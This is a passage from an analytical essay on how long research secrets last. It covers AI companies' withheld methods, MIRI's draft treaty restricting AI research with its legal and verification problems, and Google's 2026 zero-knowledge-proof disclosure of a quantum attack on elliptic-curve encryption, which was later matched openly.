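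A comparison of finished models supports this. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute. Among smaller models, the developer mattered much more, and some companies used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others.

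But a company may be efficient because it has better engineers, not a secret technique. It may also look efficient because it trains small models on text written by larger ones, which may belong to another company. Epoch AI points out that estimates of training compute usually leave out the larger model's compute. Mertens and colleagues found the highest efficiency at Microsoft, which trained some of its small models partly on such text.

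### How long company secrets last

AI companies now publish less about their best models. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not give the model's size, hardware or training method, and cited competition and safety as the reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategically important.

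The best-known secret of this period concerned reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of one, o1, in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. It also said o1 improved with more training and more time to reason. OpenAI withheld the details and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. The announcement was still more than an existence disclosure, because it revealed the general approach to rivals.

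DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model two months later. In January 2025 it released the finished version, R1, for anyone to download, with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI's lead over a downloadable model had lasted about four months.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines results from many tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, when Epoch AI had put it at three months.

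The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests, which developers cannot practise on, as on public ones. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, reported that the gap on Epoch's index had ranged from three to seven months since R1, but cautioned that standardised tests give models simpler tools than programmers use with them in practice. The gap also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

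A rival can catch up without learning the leading developer's secret, by finding another method, using more compute, or training its model on the leading model's answers. This last technique, called distillation, can copy much of a model's ability. Because OpenAI never published its method for o1, outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek rediscovered it or found a different one. Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, so a rival may also know a technique for months before it has the chips to use it.

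The four-month estimate therefore measures how long a lead in capability lasts, and a particular technique may stay secret for longer or shorter. For anyone worried about dangerous AI systems, the lead usually matters more. A company could keep its method secret for well over a decade, as IBM did with its attack on ciphers, and still protect nobody if rivals reached the same capability another way in four months.

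### When AI systems do the research

In the 1/(nr) model, an expected wait of four months means that rivals have a combined rediscovery rate of about three a year. AI systems that do research could raise both the number of searchers and each one's chance of success. If they multiplied the combined rate by five, the expected wait would fall to less than four weeks.

Automated research would probably first speed up the rediscovery of ideas that a developer can find by trial and error. Dwarkesh Podcast reports a comment by Ryan Greenblatt that many improvements in training text are of this kind. An AI system can filter the text in different ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version that produces the best model. A secret method for filtering text may therefore soon be worth little, although companies' private collections of text could keep their value.

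Ideas that work only at large scale would probably stay secret longer, because testing them takes many chips. If each test occupies a large cluster for a month, a rival with one such cluster can run only twelve tests a year, even with a thousand AI researchers. Once AI systems can easily suggest ideas, compute may become the scarcest input to making discoveries as well as to profiting from them.

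Forecasters disagree about how much these limits would matter if AI systems began to improve themselves. Ho thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than he used to believe, mainly because so much past progress came from using more compute. He does not rule it out, since AI systems might find techniques that need little additional compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow such an acceleration but not stop it.

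Automated research could also make secrets last longer if only one company has it. A developer that keeps its best research system for internal use could make discoveries faster than its rivals can repeat them. If open models continue to trail by about four months, outsiders would soon have a system as good as the one that made the discovery. But the developer would have a better one by then, and might have far more chips to run it on.

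## 2025 and 2026: proposals to restrict AI research by law and treaty

A company that keeps its methods secret cannot stop rivals from looking for them, but a government could try to do so by forbidding certain research. MIRI, which had made most of its own research private in 2018, took up this idea after it turned to policy work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The MIRI team behind it fears that superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction, and wants the halt to last until researchers can build it safely, which could take decades.

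Most of the draft concerns hardware. It would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and would require approval and monitoring for runs of more than 10^22. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about that size.

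These limits would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in about a week without permission. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as sixtyfold, which would cut the four years to just over one. Progress can also come in jumps, and by one estimate the Transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary improvement. A different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start. Scher and colleagues therefore conclude that a treaty limiting only chips would not last, and they add an article on research.

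### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII of the draft covers four kinds of work:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- ways of spreading training over many sites, if they would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities or evade the limits on training
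- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Nobody in a member country could do prohibited research, and no government could fund, host, teach or publish it. The division could move the boundary as AI changed, but MIRI explains that the treaty's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could veto its decisions. Each country would also need an agency to punish violations and a secure way for scientists to report restricted discoveries they made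 by accident.

Scher and colleagues' main precedent is the "born secret" rule of 1946, which likewise covers discoveries made outside government. They compare the Research Controls division to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that they say decides the rule's limits day to day. They also cite the law on secret patents, the arms export rules and Asilomar. A gentler precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work. The treaty could put many AI researchers out of work, and offering them similar jobs might do as much as penalties to keep them from joining a secret project.

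Article VIII would put prohibited AI research off limits to governments too, whereas under the nuclear rule American weapons laboratories kept working on bombs and kept the results secret. Spies would therefore have fewer new secrets to steal, though companies would still hold the ones they had already discovered.

The rules also define their subject differently. The 1946 law named atomic weapons and the material for them, so an official could usually tell whether a document was about them. Whether Article VIII covers a piece of research depends on what the research would lead to and on how an official interprets words such as "significantly" and "dramatically". In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" presented the Transformer mainly as a better way to translate between languages. A reviewer applying Article VIII might well have approved the paper as research on a particular application.

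The drafters know that Article VIII is unfinished. When a reader asked how they would define the banned category, one of them replied that they did not have good answers about the details. The reader's suggestions included requiring researchers to name the specific task they were trying to solve, and banning any system that still worked well when others copied it into a different field. The second rule would have caught the Transformer, but only after others had learned of it and tried it.

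### What American law would allow

A treaty cannot override the US Constitution, so the limits on research would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would lead to a classic prior restraint, a government ban on publishing something before it appears. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people, in the wording of the 1971 Pentagon Papers case.

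The documents in that case were already classified when *The New York Times* obtained them, but the newspaper printed them anyway. The government had to ask the courts to stop publication, and the Supreme Court refused. If the government classified a type of AI research, it would similarly have to sue to stop a private researcher from publishing it. It could instead prosecute people afterwards, but the idea would be public by then, and officials often avoid such trials because the evidence might reveal more secrets.

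The government could point to the destruction that nuclear weapons had caused. In September 2025 Mark and Scher noted that AI had not yet caused anything comparable, and they found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger, even one as large as extinction. The nearest precedent is the injunction against *The Progressive*, which Judge Warren granted even though he thought that building a hydrogen bomb would still take a large industry. He therefore seems to have read "immediate" loosely. Another judge could do the same for AI but would not have to, since no higher court ruled on the case. A typical AI paper would also be harder to restrain than Morland's article. The paper might make training slightly cheaper, and the government would have to show that this particular step would surely cause the damage.

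The government would probably find it easier to restrict finished models. Mark and Scher distinguish a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from the algorithms used to train it. Engineers read, teach and argue about algorithms, as cryptographers did with Bernstein's encryption program, but nobody discusses billions of weights one by one. Weights are closer to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and the appeals panel in Bernstein's case did not extend its protection to that form. The distinction is sensible but has little legal authority, since the panel's opinion no longer stands and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

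Mark and Scher think the government could require a licence to release weights even if courts treated them as speech, as long as the scheme had the safeguards missing from the rules that Bernstein challenged and the government had to justify each refusal. American law would then give the government more power over models, which are expensive to train, than over the ideas whose spread Article VIII most needs to prevent.

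Either policy would need a new law. The Supreme Court now expects an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding questions of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher found no agency with the authority to classify AI research. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had relied on a law meant to secure defence supplies, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

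A new agency would also be slow to make rules. White House review of an important rule can take 90 days before the public comments on it and another 90 days afterwards, and the comment period usually lasts 30 to 60 days. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, about twice the recent average lead of the best closed models over open ones. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from these steps. An exemption would save time, but it would also remove outsiders' chance to point out that a rule was badly drafted.

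### Detecting forbidden research

The United States and China would each want evidence that the other was obeying the rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 possible mechanisms for gathering it, but does not settle which research to ban. The paper covers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, an established company, and academics or small groups working on their own.

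| Target | Number of mechanisms | Example | A weakness of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | A small project may have nobody willing to report it |
| Declared organisations that might do restricted research | 12 | AI systems that check all their code | Inspectors must be sure that they see all of it |
| Chips that inspectors already monitor | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | It does not cover secret data centres |
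| The spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Better security for existing algorithms and data | An algorithmic secret can be small and hard to guard |

Some of these proposals have encouraging precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Other precedents are weaker. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but none has ever done so.

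AI research is harder to detect than uranium enrichment because it needs little equipment. Only the chips and data centres are conspicuous, and a project may not need many chips. About half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 sample needed no more than eight H100s. The draft treaty would leave clusters up to twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Researchers also leave notes and code, but they can encrypt or delete them.

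Larger projects would be easier to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, roughly the number a typical innovation will need by 2028 if Barnett's trend holds.

The treaty might still work if small groups could make discoveries but not benefit from them. A group that secretly discovered a compute-dependent technique, one that helps mainly in large models, would want to use it on a large cluster, and most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors could check the code for each big training run and stop any that used an unfamiliar method. This is one of Scher's best ideas, because it applies where using an insight still depends on hardware. It would fail if a government had hidden a large data centre, which he considers the most difficult problem.

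Inspectors could also keep track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview them and notice if several disappeared into a secret programme. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a new approach to AI might come from one of them or from someone unknown to the field.

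Tracking people would become less useful once AI systems could do the research, because a secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. However, Scher points out that people would object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers.

He also guesses that total effort on advanced AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative, and it rests on no data. In the 1/(nr) model, this fall would make the expected wait for a discovery 10 to 100 times as long, so a four-month wait would become about 3 to 33 years. But the model assumes that the people who remain are typical, and they might be working for a government with plenty of chips. Automated research could also make up for much of the lost effort.

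### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett asks whether governments that did not want a halt today could still impose one later. He describes 15 developments that could prevent it and sorts them into four categories:

- governments lose track of chips or cannot monitor them
- limits on training stop working, for example because algorithms improve
- someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model
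- a halt becomes politically impossible.

Barnett also judges how easily governments could reverse each development. Countries that refused inspections could later accept them. Chips that had spread widely would be hard to collect, but he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because governments cannot make researchers everywhere forget a published method. He says the same about dangerous models. Training one may take 10,000 chips or more, but a small cluster can run it, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone.

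Research restrictions could fail even after countries had agreed to them. Researchers could move to a country that did not cooperate. A government might refuse to open its classified programmes to inspectors, and its rivals would then have to worry that the programmes included banned research, even if they did not. Barnett thinks any halt lasting more than a few months would require some limits on research.

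His advice for the present is much milder. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing in a few places, develop ways to monitor chips, learn more about what AI companies are building, and start talking to one another. None of these steps would restrict research now, although he thinks ideas are among the things governments could never recover. Leaving research unrestricted for now may be realistic, given the legal obstacles in the United States. But the longer governments waited, the lower the treaty's thresholds would probably have to be and the more intrusive its inspections.

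### Objections

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their ban would extend to teaching, and it would affect far more people outside government than nuclear secrecy did in 1946. They hope to do very little damage outside AI, which seems optimistic because a cheaper way of training general-purpose models would help a hospital as well as a company seeking superintelligence. The exemption for medical AI would protect a hospital's own projects, but those projects would still miss out on general improvements.

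Scher warns that governments might use the powers needed to enforce the ban for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. The measures he lists include monitoring software on researchers' work computers and lie detector tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. If a government accused a critic of prohibited research and the evidence was classified, outsiders could not check the charge. Kantrowitz's complaint that officials use secrecy to protect bad decisions would apply here too.

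Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous to freedom than the treaty, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. They also propose narrow powers, shared control between countries and more transparency. Their comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but for anyone who doubts that it is coming, the treaty would create new surveillance powers for very little benefit. The treaty would have a review conference every three years, but every member of the Executive Council would have to agree to any fundamental change, so the restrictions could be as hard to relax as nuclear secrecy.

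The restrictions could also hinder some alignment researchers. Under the draft, one possible condition for ending the halt is that their field has spent years successfully solving alignment problems. But work that helps people understand AI can also improve it, as *Hungry Hungry Hippos* showed. The Research Controls division might class such work as controlled and let it continue, though reviews would take time and fewer outsiders might see the results. A halt would give researchers many more years, which could easily make up for slower progress. More time would help less if the hardest problems appeared only in models more capable than the treaty allowed anyone to train. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, but they think people could not recover from a failure there.

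Countries outside the treaty pose a problem similar to the one Szilard faced when he tried to win over Joliot-Curie. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their draft therefore allows sanctions against countries that try to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Attacks might work against a large data centre but would be much less effective against a few researchers with ordinary equipment. A member could also leave the treaty with a year's notice, and its researchers would keep everything they knew.

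As of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They suggest working toward one in stages. MIRI describes a first stage in which the two countries would promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips and research at home. They would later tell each other about major training runs in advance and test ways of checking compliance. Binding limits on research would come only after each side had some experience inspecting the other.

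## 2026: an attack on encryption proved but not published

Nobody has tried a treaty like MIRI's, so its effects are guesswork. Secrecy by a single research group is easier to study, and in 2026 one such secret lasted about two months. On 31 March, Google Quantum AI announced a way for a future quantum computer to break a widely used kind of encryption with fewer resources than earlier methods needed. It withheld the method but published a mathematical proof that it had one.

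The target was elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography that protects web traffic, messages and most cryptocurrencies. A user picks a secret number k and adds a fixed point P on a curve to itself k times, using a special rule for adding points. The result, Q = kP, is the public key. Computing Q from k is quick, but no one knows a practical way to compute k from Q on an ordinary computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do it. The owner of such a machine could work out other people's Bitcoin keys and spend their coins.

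No quantum computer is large enough yet to run the attack, so researchers estimate how large one would have to be. They design a circuit, meaning a sequence of operations, and count its logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are the machine's working memory, and each consists of hundreds of less reliable physical qubits. Toffoli gates are operations that account for most of the running time. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported one design for the whole attack with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another with at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The best earlier design by gate count needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits as the new designs.

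They estimated that a scaled-up version of Google's existing hardware could run the attack with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. If the machine had done half the calculation in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public one. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment in progress.

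### Why Google withheld the circuits

The Google group had published its earlier attacks on RSA in full. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Craig Gidney (2026) says he found the main improvement about a year earlier and meant to publish it too, but met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". He thought it unlikely that a machine able to run the attack would exist within a few years, but put the chance above 10%. If one did, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their encryption in time.

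Babbush and colleagues feared that criminals or hostile states would use a detailed design. They compared their decision to withhold it to coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw may wait longer than usual to publish if the flaw is hard to fix. Post-quantum cryptography, which resists quantum computers, already exists as a replacement, but moving a whole cryptocurrency to it takes years.

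They also thought it would be dangerous to hide how much computing power the attack needed, because people who believed it still needed a great deal would put off the change. An estimate without evidence could also do harm, since the value of a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence and anyone could start a panic with invented numbers. The group therefore looked for a way to give defenders a figure they could trust without revealing the circuits. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), Google said it had consulted the US government and urged other research teams to follow its example.

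### What the proof checked

A zero-knowledge proof convinces other people that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Quanta Magazine's *How Do You Prove a Secret?* gives the example of a woman who claims to know the way through a maze. Her friend looks away, and she comes out at the other end within a time limit too short for trial and error. The friend now believes that she knows a path but hasn't learned what it is.

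Google's proof was about a program that tested a secret circuit and reported whether it had passed. Google ran this program inside software that produces a certificate, which anyone can check, showing that the program ran correctly on some hidden input. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits, illustrates this with a program that adds two secret numbers and gets 5. The certificate confirms the sum without revealing the numbers, which could have been 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

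The program tested only point addition, the step that uses most of the resources in the attack. It published a hash of the circuit, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the design. It also used the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 test inputs, so Google could not pick easy ones. Then it simulated the circuit on every input, checked the answers and counted the qubits and gates. If a circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all the tests would be at most:

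0.99^9,024 ≈ 2^(−130)

A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs is good enough, because it would make the attack fail at most about 1% of the time.

Babbush and colleagues calculated the cost of the whole attack from the cost of this step. The attack processes two 256-bit numbers, 16 bits at a time, which would take 32 point additions, but known shortcuts remove four. Each addition also needs three table lookups of 2^16 Toffoli gates. For the version with fewer qubits, the total is:

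28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2^16) ≈ 81 million

This is below the 90 million that Google announced, but the proof does not cover the multiplication. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* pointed out that the proof would not catch a mistake elsewhere in the attack, and that the figure for physical qubits assumed hardware that nobody has built at that scale. The firm still found the evidence strong enough to advise all its clients to use post-quantum encryption in new systems, which is what Google had wanted defenders to do.

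### The forged proof

In mid-April, Trail of Bits published a certificate for a circuit that seemed to beat both of Google's. The circuit supposedly used 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million total operations compared with Google's 17 million, and no Toffoli gates. No real circuit could add points without Toffoli gates, but Google's checking software accepted the certificate.

Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had exploited two flaws in the testing program. Google had left out some safety checks, presumably to make the program run faster. Ryan gave it operations with invalid code numbers, which it carried out but didn't count. His circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates. Each step of a quantum calculation normally has to be reversible, and much of the difficulty of designing these circuits is clearing the memory without breaking that rule. The program also let an operation use the same qubit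 as input and output, so Ryan could erase a qubit whenever he liked and in effect pass off an ordinary calculation as a quantum one.

Google fixed the program, and Trail of Bits said that the scientific claims were unaffected. But for about two weeks, nobody outside the group could have told Google's certificate from a forged one by checking it. People had to trust Google's code, even though the proof was supposed to spare them from trusting its word. Ryan could find the flaws because Google had published that code with good instructions, but outsiders could not examine the circuits as closely.

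### Schrottenloher's circuits

About two months after the announcement, André Schrottenloher, who works in Rennes for the French research institute Inria, published complete circuit designs in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His circuits need nearly the same resources as Google's, with about 1.5% more qubits and about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates.

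| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher tested his circuits on 10,000 random inputs, simulating whole arithmetic steps instead of individual gates to save time. He released his code and described a version that works on other curves of the same general type but needs more computing resources. Google's proof covered only the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use.

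The saving comes from a better way to divide. Adding two points requires a division, which programmers do with a version of Euclid's algorithm, a long series of subtractions and halvings. A quantum circuit has to record which choice it made at each step so that it can reverse the steps later. Earlier designs used the algorithm to find the inverse of the divisor, then multiplied the other number by it. Schrottenloher's circuit first runs the algorithm on the divisor to produce the record. It then replays the record on the other number, which does the multiplication directly, and runs the first part backwards to clear the record.

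He took this idea from *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*, which Gidney, Babbush and several colleagues had published in October 2025. That paper was about a different quantum algorithm and applied the technique to polynomials instead of whole numbers.

Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google's algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. But Ryan's forgery did not reveal the method, and Gidney credits Schrottenloher as the first to match the circuits.

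### Why the secret did not last

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. He wrote that the Google group had known that anyone who read its earlier papers could work out the method, and had not expected the secret to last the year. Quantum circuits for different purposes share components such as adders and multipliers, so a group that wants to hide an improvement in one circuit must also hide it in the others. McMillan and Abelson similarly revealed a step towards plutonium in 1940, when they published a result without seeing its connection with fission. The Google group knew of the connection between its earlier paper and the hidden method when it published the proof, but that paper was already public.

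Gidney thought the method would have become known soon even without these clues. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he estimated that wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. In the 1/(nr) model, that alone would cut the expected wait by a factor of a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists also helps people find it. His example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Gidney added that a proof reveals who knows the secret, so a criminal would know whom to threaten. That would matter much more once a machine existed that could run the attack.

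A public contest supports his point about publicity. Google had released its testing program so that others could check the proof. On 30 May the company Eigen Labs used the program to start ECDSA.Fail, in which anyone could submit a better circuit for point addition, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). The contest began too late to have helped Schrottenloher, but more than 100 people joined, many of them using AI agents.

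The organisers scored each circuit by multiplying its qubits by its Toffoli gates, and lower scores were better. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, report that the best score on 26 July was 1.50 billion, about half of Google's 2.99 billion, though the contest task was slightly easier. When they adapted the winning circuit for use in the full attack, it needed 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, still fewer of each than either of Google's circuits. In October, Ivezic (2026), in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*, described an open design with 893 qubits that stayed within Google's published limit on gates. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites a claim that the whole attack would take 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates, against Google's 70 to 90 million.

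The testing program made the problem well suited to AI because it could score every attempt automatically. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, used a similar arrangement, in which language models proposed circuits and a separate program tested them. In seven of eight tasks, the models found circuits that needed fewer qubits and Toffoli gates than the best known ones. In the eighth, they found a new way to compute inverses, the kind of calculation that dominates point addition. An ordinary existence disclosure shows rivals that they can succeed, but Google's also gave them a target and an automatic way to measure how close they were.

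### Google's reasons and Gidney's conclusion

Gidney concluded that the proof had negligible benefits and that "we should just publish openly". This was his own view, and it contradicted the advice Google had given other teams two months earlier.

Google was right that defenders needed a figure they could trust, and the estimate persuaded some of them to act. But publishing the circuits would have given them stronger evidence for the same figure, because outsiders could have checked the whole calculation.

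Google's other aim was to keep the design from attackers, which would have required keeping it secret until defenders had changed their encryption. Google's target for changing its own systems is 2029, and Ethereum's is December of that year. Two months of secrecy covers less than 5% of that time. Some cryptocurrency owners will never switch, because they have lost their keys or abandoned their coins. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoin are both dormant and vulnerable.

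It is also unclear which attackers keeping the circuit secret would have stopped. Anyone able to build a machine with 500,000 physical qubits could probably hire somebody to design a good circuit. Secrecy would matter more if companies later rented out such machines, since a customer with little expertise could then run a copied design.

Secrecy also had drawbacks. Symbolic Software objected that outsiders could confirm only the statement Google had chosen to prove, and could not look for mistakes or improvements. It considered Google's group very credible, but argued that a norm must also work when less credible groups use it. Google gave no date for publishing the attack. Trail of Bits noted that coordinated disclosure normally ends with publication, often 30 days after a patch, so that defenders can study the details.

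Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation was an author of both Google's paper and the one about the contest. He called the use of the proof "academic censorship with ZK", according to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization*. The article adds that Google's talks with the US government raised questions about whether national security had influenced the decision not to publish. *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"* quotes Drake warning that people should now assume researchers are withholding their best algorithms, and that "a blackout in academic publications would be a tell-tale sign". Flerov had drawn the same inference in 1942 from the missing physics papers.

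In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared Google's group to Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and did not publish the answer. Security experts he respected told him that the comparison was wrong and that decades of experience favoured publishing. They said that if publication frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, perhaps those people needed a fright. The experts had a good case, because people can replace vulnerable encryption, whereas publishing the uranium figure would have given nobody a defence against the bomb.

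### How far the case generalises

A single case cannot show how much each of Gidney's reasons contributed. Nobody had published matching circuits by the time of Google's announcement, more than five months after the October paper came out. Someone did two months later, which suggests the announcement helped, but the timing could easily be chance. Schrottenloher already worked on this problem and had recently co-written a paper on a different circuit for it. Another group published a memory-saving method within days of the announcement, too soon to be a response to it.

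A secret might last longer if there are fewer public clues to it. IBM did not publish its attack on ciphers for well over a decade, and it neither announced the attack nor released a program for testing rival versions. But if the 2026 attack had been kept that quiet, no one would have been warned to replace their encryption.

Proof without publication also works only for claims that a computer can check. Nobody could have used it to show that a modified flu virus spreads between ferrets, because that takes an experiment on animals. It might suit an ordinary software flaw better. The finder could prove publicly that the flaw exists, give the maker time to write a patch, and then publish the details. Rivals would still learn from the proof that there was a flaw to look for.

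The leak has done no known harm, mainly because the attack still depends on hardware nobody has. According to Bischoff, the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, and Google's smaller design needs about 1,200. But better ideas are also reducing the hardware an attacker would need. In the same week as Google's announcement, a group at Caltech described a more efficient way to correct errors in some types of quantum computer. Aaronson reports the group's estimate that about 25,000 physical qubits might be enough to break Bitcoin's signatures, though such a machine would probably run much more slowly than the one Google had in mind.
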